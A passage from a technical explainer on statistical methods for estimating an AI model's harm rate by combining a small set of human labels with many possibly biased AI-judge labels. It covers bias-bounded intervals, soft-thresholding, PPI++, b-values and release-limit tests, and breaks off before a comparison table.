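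All the intervals have the same centre, so each contains the ones for smaller bounds. If the true relative bias were 0.8, the intervals for b = 1, 1.5 and 2 would all contain the true rate simultaneously in at least 95% of samples. The evaluator can therefore show the whole table without weakening the guarantee for the rows whose bounds hold. However, Alexopoulos (2026), in *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data*, warns that the guarantee covers a bound chosen in advance, but not one chosen after seeing which conclusion still holds. Armstrong and Kolesár also advise choosing the bound beforehand and reporting a range of plausible values.

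If the lowest and highest possible biases are not equally far from zero, Armstrong and Kolesár first shift the estimate to correct for the midpoint of the range. Suppose the evaluator can defend the claim that the judge under-reports harm by 0 to 2 points and never over-reports it. The midpoint is 1 point of under-reporting, so the estimate rises from 3.51% to 4.50%, and the interval has to allow for only 1 point of remaining bias in either direction. It extends 1.14 points on each side of the estimate, from 3.4% to 5.6%, and is about half as long as the interval for a bias of up to 2 points in either direction. But the evaluator needs good grounds for assuming the direction, since this judge over-reports harm when the true rate is below about 1.3%.

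### Adding or subtracting the bias instead

A simpler method, like the earlier rough calculation, extends the ordinary interval at each end by the largest possible bias. The half-length is then m + 1.96 standard errors instead of roughly m + 1.645. Lin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to correcting the estimate for each possible bias, drawing an ordinary interval around each corrected value, and taking the union of those intervals. The result is valid but longer than necessary because it guards against the maximum bias in both directions at once. When m is large, its coverage is at least 97.5%, although the evaluator asked for 95%.

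The exact critical value shortens the interval most, by about 11%, when the possible bias is between half and one standard error. The saving is much smaller for an AI judge with many labels. At b = 1 in the example, adding the whole bias gives 1.26 points instead of 1.23. Alexopoulos reports the simpler interval in a similar situation, where the bias allowance is large relative to the standard error, and an evaluator could reasonably do the same.

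Subtracting an estimated bias seems more attractive, because it would not require a bound. The obvious estimate is the gap between the judge's rate and the human rate, 3.5 − 5.0 = −1.5 points. The combined estimate contains 99.3% of the judge's bias, so the correction is 0.993 × 1.5 = 1.49 points, and adding that to 3.51% gives 5.0%. This is not a coincidence. For any data,

τ̂₀ + [γ/(1 + γ)] × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₀) − [γ/(1 + γ)] × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₀) = τ̂₀.

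The correction cancels everything that the judge contributed and returns the human-only estimate, with the human-only standard error.

PPI also subtracts an estimated bias, but it compares the two sets of labels on the same 400 answers, so much of the chance variation cancels. Lin and colleagues' argument is about separate samples, so it does not apply to PPI.

In the regression problem that Armstrong and Kolesár study, subtracting an estimated bias does not cancel the gain completely, but it makes the interval about 30% longer than the honest interval once the noise in the bias estimate is included.

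### The break-even bound

The honest interval widens as the bound grows, so beyond some bound the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. For the values of m that matter here, the half-length is

bσ₀γ / (1 + γ) + 1.645 × σ₀ / √(1 + γ).

The human-only half-length is 1.96σ₀. Setting the two equal and solving for b gives

break-even b = (1.96 − 1.645/√(1 + γ)) × (1 + γ)/γ.

With γ = 141, the break-even bound is 1.83 human standard errors, or 2.0 percentage points. An evaluator who can't rule out a judge bias of more than 2.0 points gets a longer interval from the combined estimate than from the 400 human labels alone. Even infinitely many judge labels would raise this bound only to 1.96 human standard errors, or 2.14 points, which is the margin of error of the human labels alone.

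PPI++ also needs no bound, and it is a stricter standard than the human-only interval because its half-length is 1.52 points rather than 2.14. Using the PPI++ half-length lowers the break-even bound to 1.38 points (1.27 human standard errors), slightly above the earlier rough figure of 1.3. The judge's shortfall of 1.5 points on the shared answers exceeds this, so the sample alone cannot justify a bound tight enough to improve on PPI++.

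The value of assuming a bound can also be measured in human labels. At b = 1, the honest interval extends 1.23 points either way. PPI++ would need about 610 human labels instead of 400 to reach the same precision, so the assumption saves the evaluator from labelling about 210 more answers. If the evaluator can afford those labels, buying them is clearly better than defending the assumption. Assuming b = 0.5 saves many more labels, because PPI++ would need about 2,000 to match it, but the evaluator has to be confident that the judge is within 0.54 points of the truth.

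These break-even bounds apply to the precision weights, which don't depend on the bound. An evaluator who has settled on one bound can instead choose the weight that makes the honest interval shortest, much as Armstrong and Kolesár choose how much nearby data to use. At b = 1, the best weight on the judge is about 93%, and the half-length falls from 1.23 to 1.20 points. At b = 2, the best weight is about 22%, and the half-length falls from 2.31 to 1.90 points, which makes the interval shorter than the human-only one. A tuned interval is never longer than the human-only interval, because the evaluator can always give the judge zero weight. However, the estimate then changes with the bound, from about 3.6% at b = 1 to 4.7% at b = 2, so the intervals no longer share a centre. Lin and colleagues keep one estimate for all bounds, and the soft-thresholding estimate they recommend limits the judge's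 influence in another way.

### When people and the judge label the same answers

So far the judge-only estimate has come from 40,000 answers that no person read. If the judge's sample includes the human-labelled answers, the two estimates are correlated, and the formula for the standard error is wrong. Lin and colleagues solve this by removing from the judge's estimate the part that moves with the human one. Let r be the correlation between the two estimates and let k = rσ₁/σ₀. Then

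adjusted judge estimate = (τ̂₁ − kτ̂₀) / (1 − k).

The subtraction makes the result independent of the human-only estimate, and the division makes it an estimate of τ again. The division also magnifies the judge's bias to Δ/(1 − k). The new variance is (1 − r²)σ₁² / (1 − k)². The evaluator uses these values in the earlier formulas, with b/(1 − k) in place of b. This assumes that k is below 1, which is true whenever the judge's estimate is more precise than the human-only one.

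For harmful-or-safe labels, k is the gap between the judge's flag rates on harmful and safe answers (0.595 in the example) multiplied by the share of the judge's answers that people also labelled. If the evaluator adds the 400 shared answers to the judge's 40,000, that share is 1% and k is 0.006. The adjustment barely changes the half-length at b = 1, from 1.23 to 1.24 points.

The correlation between the two estimates matters a great deal if the judge has labelled only the same 400 answers. Treating the estimates as independent would give the combined estimate a standard error of 0.70 points, when the correct figure is 0.91. Even with an unbiased judge, the supposed 95% interval would then contain the true rate only 87% of the time. With the correct standard error, the half-length is 1.77 points at b = 0 and 2.33 at b = 1, and the latter is already wider than for the human-only interval.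 The break-even bound falls to 0.83 points because a judge that has labelled no additional answers adds little precision.

The same adjustment lets the evaluator combine the judge's estimate with the PPI++ estimate instead of the human-only one. PPI++ already uses the judge's 40,000 labels, so the two estimates are correlated, but k is only 0.012. The break-even bound is again about 1.4 points.

### Stating the bound in percentage points

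The formulas measure bias in units of σ₀, the human standard error. Lin and colleagues chose this unit because the critical value then depends on the two standard errors only through γ, and because rescaling the outcome, say from dollars to thousands of dollars, doesn't change the bound. The drawback is that the unit shrinks as people label more answers.

If the number of human labels rises from 400 to 1,600 and the harm rate stays at 5%, keeping b = 1 lowers the limit on the judge's bias from 1.09 to 0.54 points. The half-length of the honest interval falls from 1.23 to 0.68 points, nearly all because of this stricter assumption. If the limit stays at 1.09 points, b must rise to 2, and the half-length is 1.21 points. The human-only interval has a half-length of 1.07 points, so at this limit the combined estimate is worse than the human labels alone.

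The unit also depends on the harm rate. With 400 labels and a true rate of 1%, the human standard error is about 0.50 points, so b = 1 allows less than half the bias that it allows at 5%. Chance variation in the sample changes the unit too, so b = 1 would equal 1.01 points if the sample had 17 harmful answers and 1.23 points if it had 26.

Zou and Ding also divide bias by a standard error and compare this with Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size that divides a difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. The comparison is helpful for results measured on different scales, but a standard error shrinks as the sample grows, unlike a standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, reports how far the assumptions can be violated before a conclusion no longer holds. He expresses this in the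 units of the outcome, which suits harm rates better because they are already in percentage points.

Evaluators should therefore set the limit in percentage points first, convert it to b for the calculation, and report both along with the number of human labels. In the example, they would state a bias limit of 1.1 percentage points in either direction, or b = 1.0 with 400 human labels. A reader who knows something about the judge can then decide whether 1.1 points is believable, and another evaluator with a different number of labels can apply the same limit.

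## Combining rules that limit the damage from a biased judge

The precision-weighted estimate carries almost all of the judge's bias, however large, so its error has no upper limit. Suppose a change to the judge's instructions makes it miss nearly all harm. It flags only 0.5% of the 40,000 answers, while the reviewers still find 5.0% of their 400 harmful. The gap is more than four standard errors of the human estimate, far too large to be chance, but the precision-weighted estimate is still 0.5%. The judge's weight even rises from 99.3% to 99.9%, because flagging fewer answers makes its standard error smaller.

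An honest interval is reliable only if the bias is within the assumed bound, so statisticians have looked for estimates that use the gap between the two figures to limit the judge's influence. The harm rates below are again new calculations.

### Dropping the judge or capping its pull

If the judge were unbiased, the gap τ̂₁ − τ̂₀ would be due to chance alone and would have a standard error of

σ = √(σ₀² + σ₁²).

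The *pretest estimate* begins with a significance test. If the gap is no larger than 1.96σ, the evaluator uses the precision-weighted estimate. If it is larger, the evaluator discards the judge:

pretest estimate = τ̂₀ + [γ/(1 + γ)] × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₀) when |τ̂₁ − τ̂₀| ≤ 1.96σ, and τ̂₀ otherwise.

The *soft-thresholding estimate* is the same for small gaps. For large ones, it keeps the judge but treats the gap as if it were exactly 1.96σ:

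soft-thresholding estimate = τ̂₀ ± [γ/(1 + γ)] × 1.96σ when |τ̂₁ − τ̂₀| > 1.96σ,

with a plus sign if the judge's figure is the higher one. Lin and colleagues use 1.96 as a default, but they treat it as a setting that trades bias against variance, and an evaluator can choose another threshold.

In the running example, 1.96σ is 2.14 points and the gap is 1.5 points, so both rules give the precision-weighted figure of 3.5%. With the broken judge that flags 0.5%, the pretest estimate is 5.0% and the soft-thresholding estimate is 2.9%, the bottom of the human 95% interval. This is because, when the judge is very precise, soft-thresholding effectively uses the judge's figure if it lies inside the human interval and the nearest end of the interval if it does not.

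The pretest estimate jumps at the threshold. If the reviewers had found 23 harmful answers instead of 20, the gap would just pass the test and the estimate would be 3.5%. With 24, the gap would fail and the estimate would be 6.0%, so one answer out of 400 would move the reported harm rate by 2.5 points. The same change would move the soft-thresholding estimate from 3.5% to 3.7%.

### Why soft-thresholding intervals are easy to compute

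Lin and colleagues prove that for soft-thresholding, as for precision weighting, coverage falls steadily as the bias grows in either direction. The evaluator therefore only has to find the half-length that gives 95% coverage when the bias is at its bound.

This is because, with the random error in both samples held fixed, increasing the judge's bias moves the soft-thresholding estimate in the direction of the bias until it reaches the cap, where it stays. As the bias grows, more samples therefore give an estimate that is too far off in that direction, and the reduction in misses in the other direction is too small to make up for them.

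The pretest estimate moves back when the bias is large enough to make the evaluator drop the judge. Its coverage is good when the bias is tiny, poor when the bias is moderate and good again when the bias is obvious, so the evaluator has to check every bias between zero and the bound to find the worst one.

The table shows how far the honest 95% interval extends on each side, in percentage points. The human-only interval extends 2.14 points.

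| Bias bound b | Bound in points | Precision-weighted | Pretest | Soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 1.97 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.97 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 3.40 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 4.36 | 4.48 | 3.74 | 3.92 |
| No limit | – | No limit | 3.74 | 3.92 |

For small bounds, soft-thresholding gives practically the same interval as precision weighting, while the pretest interval is barely shorter than the human one. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern for small bounds in their data on schooling and earnings. If the judge is precise and nearly unbiased, almost all of the gap between its figure and the reviewers' figure comes from the human sample's own error. A gap that fails the test then means that the reviewers' figure is unusually far from the truth. The pretest does badly because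 it drops the judge in these cases and relies on the reviewers' figure.

### The price of the cap

The largest half-length for soft-thresholding follows from a short calculation. When the judge's bias is very large, the gap always exceeds the threshold, so the estimate is the human-only estimate shifted by the full cap. Since σ equals σ₀ × √((1 + γ)/γ), the cap is

[γ/(1 + γ)] × 1.96σ = 1.96 × √(γ/(1 + γ)) × σ₀.

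The estimate's error then follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ₀, centred on the cap instead of zero. As with the precision-weighted interval, the half-length is the size of this bias plus 1.645 standard errors:

largest half-length = [1.96 × √(γ/(1 + γ)) + 1.645] × σ₀.

For a very precise judge, the square root is close to 1 and the half-length approaches 3.6σ₀, compared with 1.96σ₀ for the human labels alone. In the example, the half-length is 3.92 points, so an evaluator who assumes no bound on the judge's bias gets an interval from zero to 7.4%, much wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

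The cap also doesn't make looser bounds on the judge's bias worthwhile. The soft-thresholding interval becomes longer than the human-only interval at a bound of 1.86 human standard errors, almost the same as the 1.83 for precision weighting.

Soft-thresholding protects the evaluator against a wrong bound. If they assume b = 1 and the true bias is 1.5 points, the soft-thresholding interval contains the true harm rate about 20% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the precision-weighted interval. Its coverage stays at about 20% for larger biases. This is still far below the nominal 95%, so soft-thresholding protects the estimate much more than the interval.

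### Estimates that need no bound

Armstrong and colleagues ask how well an analyst can estimate a quantity without assuming a bound on the bias. They compare each rule for combining the two estimates with an *oracle*, an imaginary analyst who knows the size of the bias but not its direction and makes the best use of that knowledge. For each rule, they find the largest percentage by which its mean squared error exceeds the oracle's across all possible biases. The *optimally adaptive* estimate minimizes this percentage.

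In the paper's newspaper example, where the variance ratio is only 2.4, the optimally adaptive estimate's mean squared error is never more than 44% above the oracle's. This estimate has no simple formula, but soft-thresholding with a threshold of 0.64 instead of 1.96 comes close, with a maximum of 46%. The pretest's error is 118% above the oracle's when the bias is about 1.96 standard errors of the gap, and a table in the paper lists its worst case as 134%. Both adaptive rules give an estimate of 0.36 percentage points for the increase in turnout from an additional newspaper, between the published estimates of 0.26 and 0.43.

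These are good results for a rule that requires no judgment about the bias. But an honest interval around an adaptive estimate still needs a bound on the bias, because no interval can adapt to the bias in the same way. As a compromise, Armstrong and colleagues suggest putting the usual human-only margin, 1.96σ₀, around the soft-thresholding estimate. In the newspaper example, they find that this interval's coverage stays between 93% and 98% whatever the bias.

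### When the judge is far more precise

Armstrong and colleagues warn that adaptation works much less well when one estimate is orders of magnitude more precise than the other. If the precise estimate is unbiased, the oracle uses it and has a tiny error, while a rule that gives it too little weight does many times worse. A rule designed to stay close to the oracle therefore has to follow the precise estimate unless the evidence against it is strong, which exposes the analyst to a large error when the bias is moderate or large. They prove that no rule can avoid this problem, because the smallest achievable worst-case percentage increase over the oracle's error grows without limit as the precision ratio rises, roughly in proportion to the ratio's logarithm.

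Their illustration uses two estimates of how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. The estimate they treat as unbiased is 0.102, with a standard error of 0.0239, and the more precise one is 0.071, with a standard error of 0.0003. The variances differ by a factor of about 6,300. The two estimates are 1.3 standard errors apart, so both adaptive rules return 0.071. An analyst who chose either rule before seeing the data would have accepted a worst-case mean squared error more than five times that of the unbiased estimate. They doubt that anyone worried about bias would agree to this.

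The harm example, with a variance ratio of 141, lies between their two cases. Their approximate formula for the best soft threshold can be written as

threshold = 0.45 + 0.24 × ln(1 + γ),

which gives 1.64. (They fitted the formula to ratios up to about 100, so this is a slight extrapolation.) The gap in the example is 1.37 standard errors. The adaptive rule therefore accepts the judge's figure in full and reports 3.5%, just as it did for schooling. If the judge is unbiased, the rule's mean squared error is 5.5 times the oracle's, though still only 4% of the human-only error. If the judge is badly biased, the error is up to 3.7 times the human-only error. The reassuring 46% from the newspaper example does not carry over to a judge with 40,000 labels.

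For such cases Armstrong and colleagues recommend limiting the worst-case mean squared error directly, for example to 50% above that of the unbiased estimate. With soft-thresholding this is simple, because the worst-case error is the human-only variance plus the square of the cap. With threshold c,

worst-case mean squared error = σ₀² × [1 + c² × γ/(1 + γ)].

A limit of 50% requires a threshold of about 0.71. The judge can then move the human estimate by at most 0.77 points, and the example's harm rate becomes 4.2%. For schooling, the same limit gives an estimate of 0.085, roughly halfway between the two original estimates.

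The formula also casts doubt on one of Lin and colleagues' reasons for preferring soft-thresholding, its lower worst-case error. At the default threshold of 1.96, the worst-case error in the harm example is 4.8 times the human-only error for soft-thresholding and 2.5 times for the pretest. Soft-thresholding does better only with a lower threshold. At 0.71, it matches the default pretest when the judge is unbiased, and its worst-case error is 1.5 times the human-only error instead of 2.5. The default threshold is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who wants soft-thresholding to be robust to a bad judge. The lower threshold also makes it safer to use the human-only margin around the soft-thresholding estimate. The margin's coverage could fall to 50% with a threshold of 1.96, but no lower than 89% with 0.71.

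### Weighting the judge by the observed gap

A simpler rule changes the judge's weight gradually and has no threshold. If the evaluator knew the judge's bias Δ, the weight on the judge that minimises the mean squared error would be

σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁² + Δ²).

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D’Amour and colleagues, 2023) studies the *plug-in estimate*, which puts an estimate of the bias into this kind of formula. Using the observed gap of 1.5 points for Δ gives the judge a weight of 34%, and the estimated harm rate is then 4.5%.

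*Bias-robust Integration of Observational and Experimental Estimators* (Oberst and Sontag, 2022), an earlier version of the work, states that for any bias, the mean squared error is at most a small multiple of the unbiased estimate's. In simulations, it approaches the unbiased estimate's error as the bias grows without limit. Soft-thresholding has only the first property, because the judge still shifts the estimate by the full cap however far off its figure is. In the harm example, the plug-in estimate's error is at worst about 25% above the human-only error, and it is below the human-only error when the judge's bias is less than about 1.6 points.

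Oberst and colleagues call this limit the *bias threshold*. In every setting they simulated, the plug-in estimate had a higher bias threshold than the other methods they tested. They also explain why every such rule has a threshold. A rule that uses only the two estimates and their standard errors cannot beat the unbiased estimate at every possible bias, because its only information about the bias is the gap between the two estimates. If the estimates are independent, that gap is at least as noisy as the unbiased estimate.

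PPI++ avoids this limitation because it also uses the paired human and judge labels on the 400 shared answers. The table shows each rule's mean squared error as a multiple of the human-only value.

| Estimate | Harm rate in the example | Error if the judge is unbiased | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 5.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Precision-weighted | 3.5% | 0.01 | No limit |
| Pretest, threshold 1.96 | 3.5% | 0.28 | 2.5 |
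| Soft-thresholding, 1.96 | 3.5% | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| Soft-thresholding, 1.64 | 3.5% | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| Soft-thresholding, 0.71 | 4.2% | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| Plug-in | 4.5% | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| PPI++ | 5.0% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Soft-thresholding from PPI++, 0.71 | 4.5% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The plug-in estimate is hardly better than PPI++ when the judge is unbiased and much worse when the judge is biased. Soft-thresholding from the human-only estimate with a threshold of 0.71 has a smaller error than PPI++ only if the judge's bias is below about 0.75 points, which is half the shortfall on the shared answers.

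The last row starts from PPI++ instead of the human-only estimate and lets the judge's estimate shift it. Because PPI++ has about half the human-only error, a worst-case error 50% above that of PPI++ is still below the human-only error. An evaluator with a random sample labelled by both people and the judge can therefore gain from trusting the judge a little without risking a worse estimate than the human labels alone would give. The capped rules that start from the human-only estimate are for evaluators who have only the two summary figures, such as those rereading a published evaluation.

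### Several judges

An evaluator might hope to reduce the bias by using several judges. Lin and colleagues extend their method to this case, with a separate bound for each judge. If judge j has variance ratio γⱼ and bias bound bⱼ, its weight in the precision-weighted estimate is γⱼ divided by 1 plus the sum of all the ratios. The bounds allow each judge to err in either direction, so the worst case is that all of them err in the same direction:

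worst-case bias = σ₀ × (γ₁b₁ + γ₂b₂ + …) / (1 + γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

Apart from the small share that goes to the human sample, this is a weighted average of the judges' bounds. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest value, so adding judges cannot bring the worst-case bias below the best judge's bound, except by the human share.

Suppose three judges each have a bound of b = 1 and each labels its own 40,000 answers. The worst-case bias is 1.09 points, slightly more than with one judge, because the human sample has less weight. The half-length falls only from 1.23 to 1.17 points, entirely because the random error is smaller. Adding a judge with a looser bound can increase the half-length. If one judge has a bound of 0.5 and the evaluator adds an equally precise one with a bound of 2, the half-length more than doubles, from 0.69 to 1.46 points.

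Averaging would reduce the bias if some judges over-reported harm and others under-reported it. The separate bounds do not imply that the judges err in opposite directions, so this assumption needs its own evidence. Judges that share training data or instructions may well miss the same kinds of harm.

The problem remains with soft-thresholding. Lin and colleagues compare each judge with the human estimate separately and limit how far each can move the estimate, so in the example three judges together can move it by 2.1 points, the same as one. Agreement among the judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each test compares a judge with the same 400 human labels. With judges this precise, the gaps between the judges and the human estimate have a correlation of about 0.99, so one unlucky sample of human labels could make three good judges fail together.

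The formulas also assume that the judges' estimates are independent, which is false if the judges score the same answers. If a batch of 40,000 happens to contain more harmful answers than usual, every judge tends to flag more answers. For three judges with the error rates of the running example, labels on the same answer would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the judges' mistakes were unrelated once the true label is known. The standard error of their average would then be 0.075 points instead of the 0.053 that the independence formula gives. If the judges also made the same mistakes, the standard error would be closer to the 0.092 points of a single judge.

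An evaluator can avoid this error by treating the panel as one judge. They combine the judges' labels for each answer, by averaging or majority vote, and compute the standard error from the combined labels, which accounts for the correlation. They then assume one bound for the panel's bias. If they average the three judges' labels and assume a bound of b = 1, the half-length is 1.21 points, so adding two judges and 80,000 labels shortens the interval by 0.02 points on each side.

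## Testing whether a harm rate is below a limit

A release rule might require a model's harm rate to be below some limit, such as 5%. To apply the rule, an evaluator can calculate a *one-sided upper bound*, a number that is at or above the true harm rate in at least 95% of samples. The model passes if the upper bound is below the limit. A model whose true rate is at or above the limit then passes at most 5% of the time.

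An ordinary one-sided 95% upper bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate instead of 1.96, because the full 5% chance of error is on one side. In the running example, the human-only upper bound is 5.0 + 1.645 × 1.09, or 6.8%. The upper bound from PPI++, which corrects the judge with the human labels, is 6.3%. Neither is below 5%, so the model does not pass at that limit without an assumption about the judge. The one-sided lower bound from PPI++ is 3.7%, so the true harm rate could be on either side of the limit.

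### An upper bound that allows for judge bias

An upper bound on the harm rate can be too low when the judge under-reports harm. Over-reporting raises the bound unnecessarily, which may fail a safe model but does not pass an unsafe one. The worst case within a bias bound b is therefore a judge bias of −bσ₀.

The precision-weighted estimate carries γ/(1 + γ) of the judge's bias, so in the worst case it is too low by bσ₀γ/(1 + γ) on average. Chance makes it fall more than another 1.645 of its own standard errors below that average in only 5% of samples. Adding both amounts gives

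upper bound = precision-weighted estimate + 1.645 × σ₀/√(1 + γ) + bσ₀γ/(1 + γ).

Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for a lower bound. A one-sided bound is simpler than the two-sided interval because only misses on one side count, so the evaluator doesn't need a folded normal distribution.

In the example, the three terms are 3.51, 0.15 and 1.08b, so the upper bound is 3.66 + 1.08b percent.

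| Bias bound b | Bound in points | Upper bound on harm rate | Passes at 5%? | Passes at 6.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 4.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.09 | 4.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1.63 | 5.3% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.18 | 5.8% | No | Yes |
| 2.5 | 2.72 | 6.4% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3.27 | 6.9% | No | No |

The evaluator only has to justify a limit on how much harm the judge under-reports, because over-reporting cannot make the upper bound invalid. This is a weaker assumption than a bound in both directions, but it concerns the direction in which judges may be most prone to err. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge's instructions included worked examples. When most of the examples accepted the answer, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated measured accuracy on one video-question benchmark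 by 26.8 points. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, the judge stayed close to the human consensus. If a safety judge behaved the same way, a careless choice of examples could make it miss harm but would be less likely to make it raise false alarms.

### The b-value

The *b-value* is the smallest bias bound at which a conclusion from the combined estimate no longer holds. Lin and colleagues define it for the claim that an effect is not zero, as the bound at which the confidence interval first includes zero. For a release decision, it is the bound at which the upper bound on the harm rate reaches the limit. Setting the upper bound equal to the limit and solving for b gives

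b-value = (limit − precision-weighted estimate − 1.645 × σ₀/√(1 + γ)) × (1 + γ) / (γσ₀).

With a limit of 5%, this is (5 − 3.66)/1.08 = 1.24. Multiplying by σ₀ gives 1.35 percentage points. If the upper bound is above the limit at b = 0, the b-value is zero and the model fails even if the judge is unbiased.

The soft-thresholding estimate, which caps the judge's influence, has no such formula, so Lin and colleagues find the b-value with a single numerical search. They fix the margin at the distance between the estimate and the value being tested, then look for the bias at which coverage falls to exactly 95%. This takes less work than calculating the upper bound for one value of b after another, which would require a separate search each time. In the example, the b-value is 1.25, almost the same as for precision weighting.

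The b-value is the smallest bias in one estimate that would overturn a conclusion. It resembles the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017 for observational studies. The E-value is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the observed link between them.

When the judge is as precise as this one, the b-value in percentage points is approximately the limit minus the judge's one-sided upper bound, ignoring bias. Here the limit is 5% and the bound is 3.65%, a difference of 1.35 points. The human labels matter mainly because they set the unit in which the evaluator expresses b.

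### Two limits in the running example

At a 5% limit, the model passes if the judge under-reports harm by less than 1.35 points. On the 400 shared answers, the judge under-reported harm by 1.5 points, which would make the model fail. The 95% interval for the judge's bias runs from −3.0 points to about zero, so the true under-reporting could be below 1.35 points. But passing the model means assuming that the judge under-reports harm by less than it did on the shared answers.

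Assuming the wrong value of b can make an evaluator much more likely to pass a model that should fail. Suppose the model's true harm rate is exactly 5%, so it should not pass, and the judge's bias is −1.5 points. An evaluator who assumed b = 1 would pass the model 99.7% of the time instead of at most 5%.

The conclusion also depends on how far the evaluator lets the judge move the human estimate. With the lower soft threshold of 0.71, the combined estimate is 4.2%. Its upper bound is about 5.25% even if the judge is unbiased, so the b-value is zero. Lin and colleagues prefer procedures with larger b-values because the conclusions are then robust to more bias. However, an evaluator who tried several thresholds and kept the one with the largest b-value would be choosing the threshold based on the result it gives.

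With a limit of 6.5%, the b-value rises to 2.62, or 2.86 points, well above the estimated shortfall. But the model also passes without any bias bound, because the PPI++ upper bound is 6.3%. It would fail with human labels alone, which give an upper bound of 6.8%, so the judge's labels change the decision. PPI++ uses those labels with a correction that requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy, so the b-value is only a secondary check here.

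### The schooling application

Lin and colleagues demonstrate the method on a 1991 study by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger of how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. The first estimate compares the earnings of people with more and less schooling. It is precise but may be biased, because people who stay in school longer may differ in other ways that affect their pay. The second estimate uses quarter of birth, which affects how long school-leaving laws keep a pupil in school and, by assumption, has no other effect on earnings. Lin and colleagues treat this estimate as unbiased, but it is much noisier than the first.

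In the full sample, the noisy estimate alone rules out a zero effect. In the smaller sample of black men, its 95% interval includes zero, but combining it with the precise comparison gives an interval that excludes zero as long as the assumed bias is small. The b-value is meant for cases like this second one, where the unbiased evidence is inconclusive and the precise evidence points to a conclusion. It measures how large the bias can be before that conclusion no longer holds. The 5% limit in the harm example has the same structure.

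Lin and colleagues plot intervals against the bias bound for both samples but do not state the b-values in the text. The two schooling estimates that Armstrong and colleagues analysed give a b-value of about 3. At that bound, almost all of the precise estimate could be bias. But the noisy estimate is more than four standard errors from zero, so a reader who accepts it as unbiased can conclude that schooling raises earnings without using the b-value.

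### A test based on the judge's error rates

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test a model against a limit without assuming a bias bound. They ask how often the judge would flag answers if the model's harm rate were exactly at the limit. With the false positive and false negative rates written as FPR and FNR,

flag rate at the limit = FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR) × limit.

If the harm rate were at the 6.5% limit, the judge would be expected to flag 4.39% of answers, based on its error rates on the 400 shared answers. A flag rate clearly below 4.39% is therefore evidence that the harm rate is below 6.5%.

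The error rates are themselves estimates, so the test sets a stricter pass mark. Write f for the flag rate at the limit, N for the number of judge-only answers, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of harmful and safe answers in the human sample. Then

pass mark = f − 1.645 × √( f(1 − f)/N + limit² × FNR(1 − FNR)/n₁ + (1 − limit)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ).

In the example, the pass mark is 3.1%. The judge flagged 3.5%, so the model does not pass, although it passes with PPI++. The test is essentially the Rogan-Gladen correction turned into a decision rule, and it is also weakened by having only 20 harmful answers in the human sample. If the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the pass mark would be 4.2% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap" and prove that it remains however many answers the judge labels.

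The test assumes that the human labels are correct, that the judge flags harmful answers more often than safe ones, and that its error rates are the same in both sets of answers. Feng and colleagues claim in the abstract that the test controls false passes in finite samples, but their theorem gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the false-pass rate by 5% plus terms of unstated size that shrink as the square roots of N, n₁ and n₀ grow. With 20 harmful answers and 2 false alarms, the extra error could be substantial. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact binomial methods for such cases.

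They also derive when the test is more likely to pass a safe model than human labels alone. For large samples, the condition is

(1 − FNR − FPR)² > [ limit² × FNR(1 − FNR)/τ + (1 − limit)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − τ) ] / [ τ(1 − τ) ].

At a limit of 6.5% and a true rate of 5%, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.53, so human labels alone are better. The test would be worth using only if the judge missed fewer than about 30% of harmful answers, instead of 40%.

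### How the test performed

Feng and colleagues simulated evaluations with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They then tested small language models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and the answers of Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, to safety-related prompts. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each procedure kept false passes at about 5%. The new test had more power than human labels alone when the judge was good, but less when it was poor. PPI usually had more power than the new test, and a version of the test given the true error rates had the most. Feng and colleagues accept the loss of power relative to PPI because their test shows how the judge's error rates affect the decision, which helps an evaluator choose a judge.

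One of their examples shows how the test can fail. A hate-speech classifier had a true error rate of 41% against a limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human-labelled items, the judge caught all 8 errors but also flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications. This implied that the judge would flag 67% of items from a classifier at the limit. It flagged only 44.7% of the large set, so the classifier passed. The small sample had greatly overstated how often the judge flags correct classifications, and the test did not directly use the sample's error rate of 32% (8 in 25), which was already above the limit. Applying PPI++ to the same 25 pairs of labels gives an estimated error rate of 21% with an upper bound of about 35%. Because that bound is above the limit, the classifier would not have passed.

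Feng and colleagues also tried restricting the estimated error rates to a range assumed in advance, such as within 5% of their true values. This made safe models more likely to pass, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. However, unsafe models can pass too often if the assumed range is wrong, and assuming a bound on the judge's bias carries the same risk.

### When each method has the advantage

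The table compares the methods at a 5% limit, with 400 human labels, 40,000 judge labels and a judge with the running example's error rates. Its figures are new, approximate calculations. A good test passes the model with a 3% harm rate and fails the one with a 5% harm rate.

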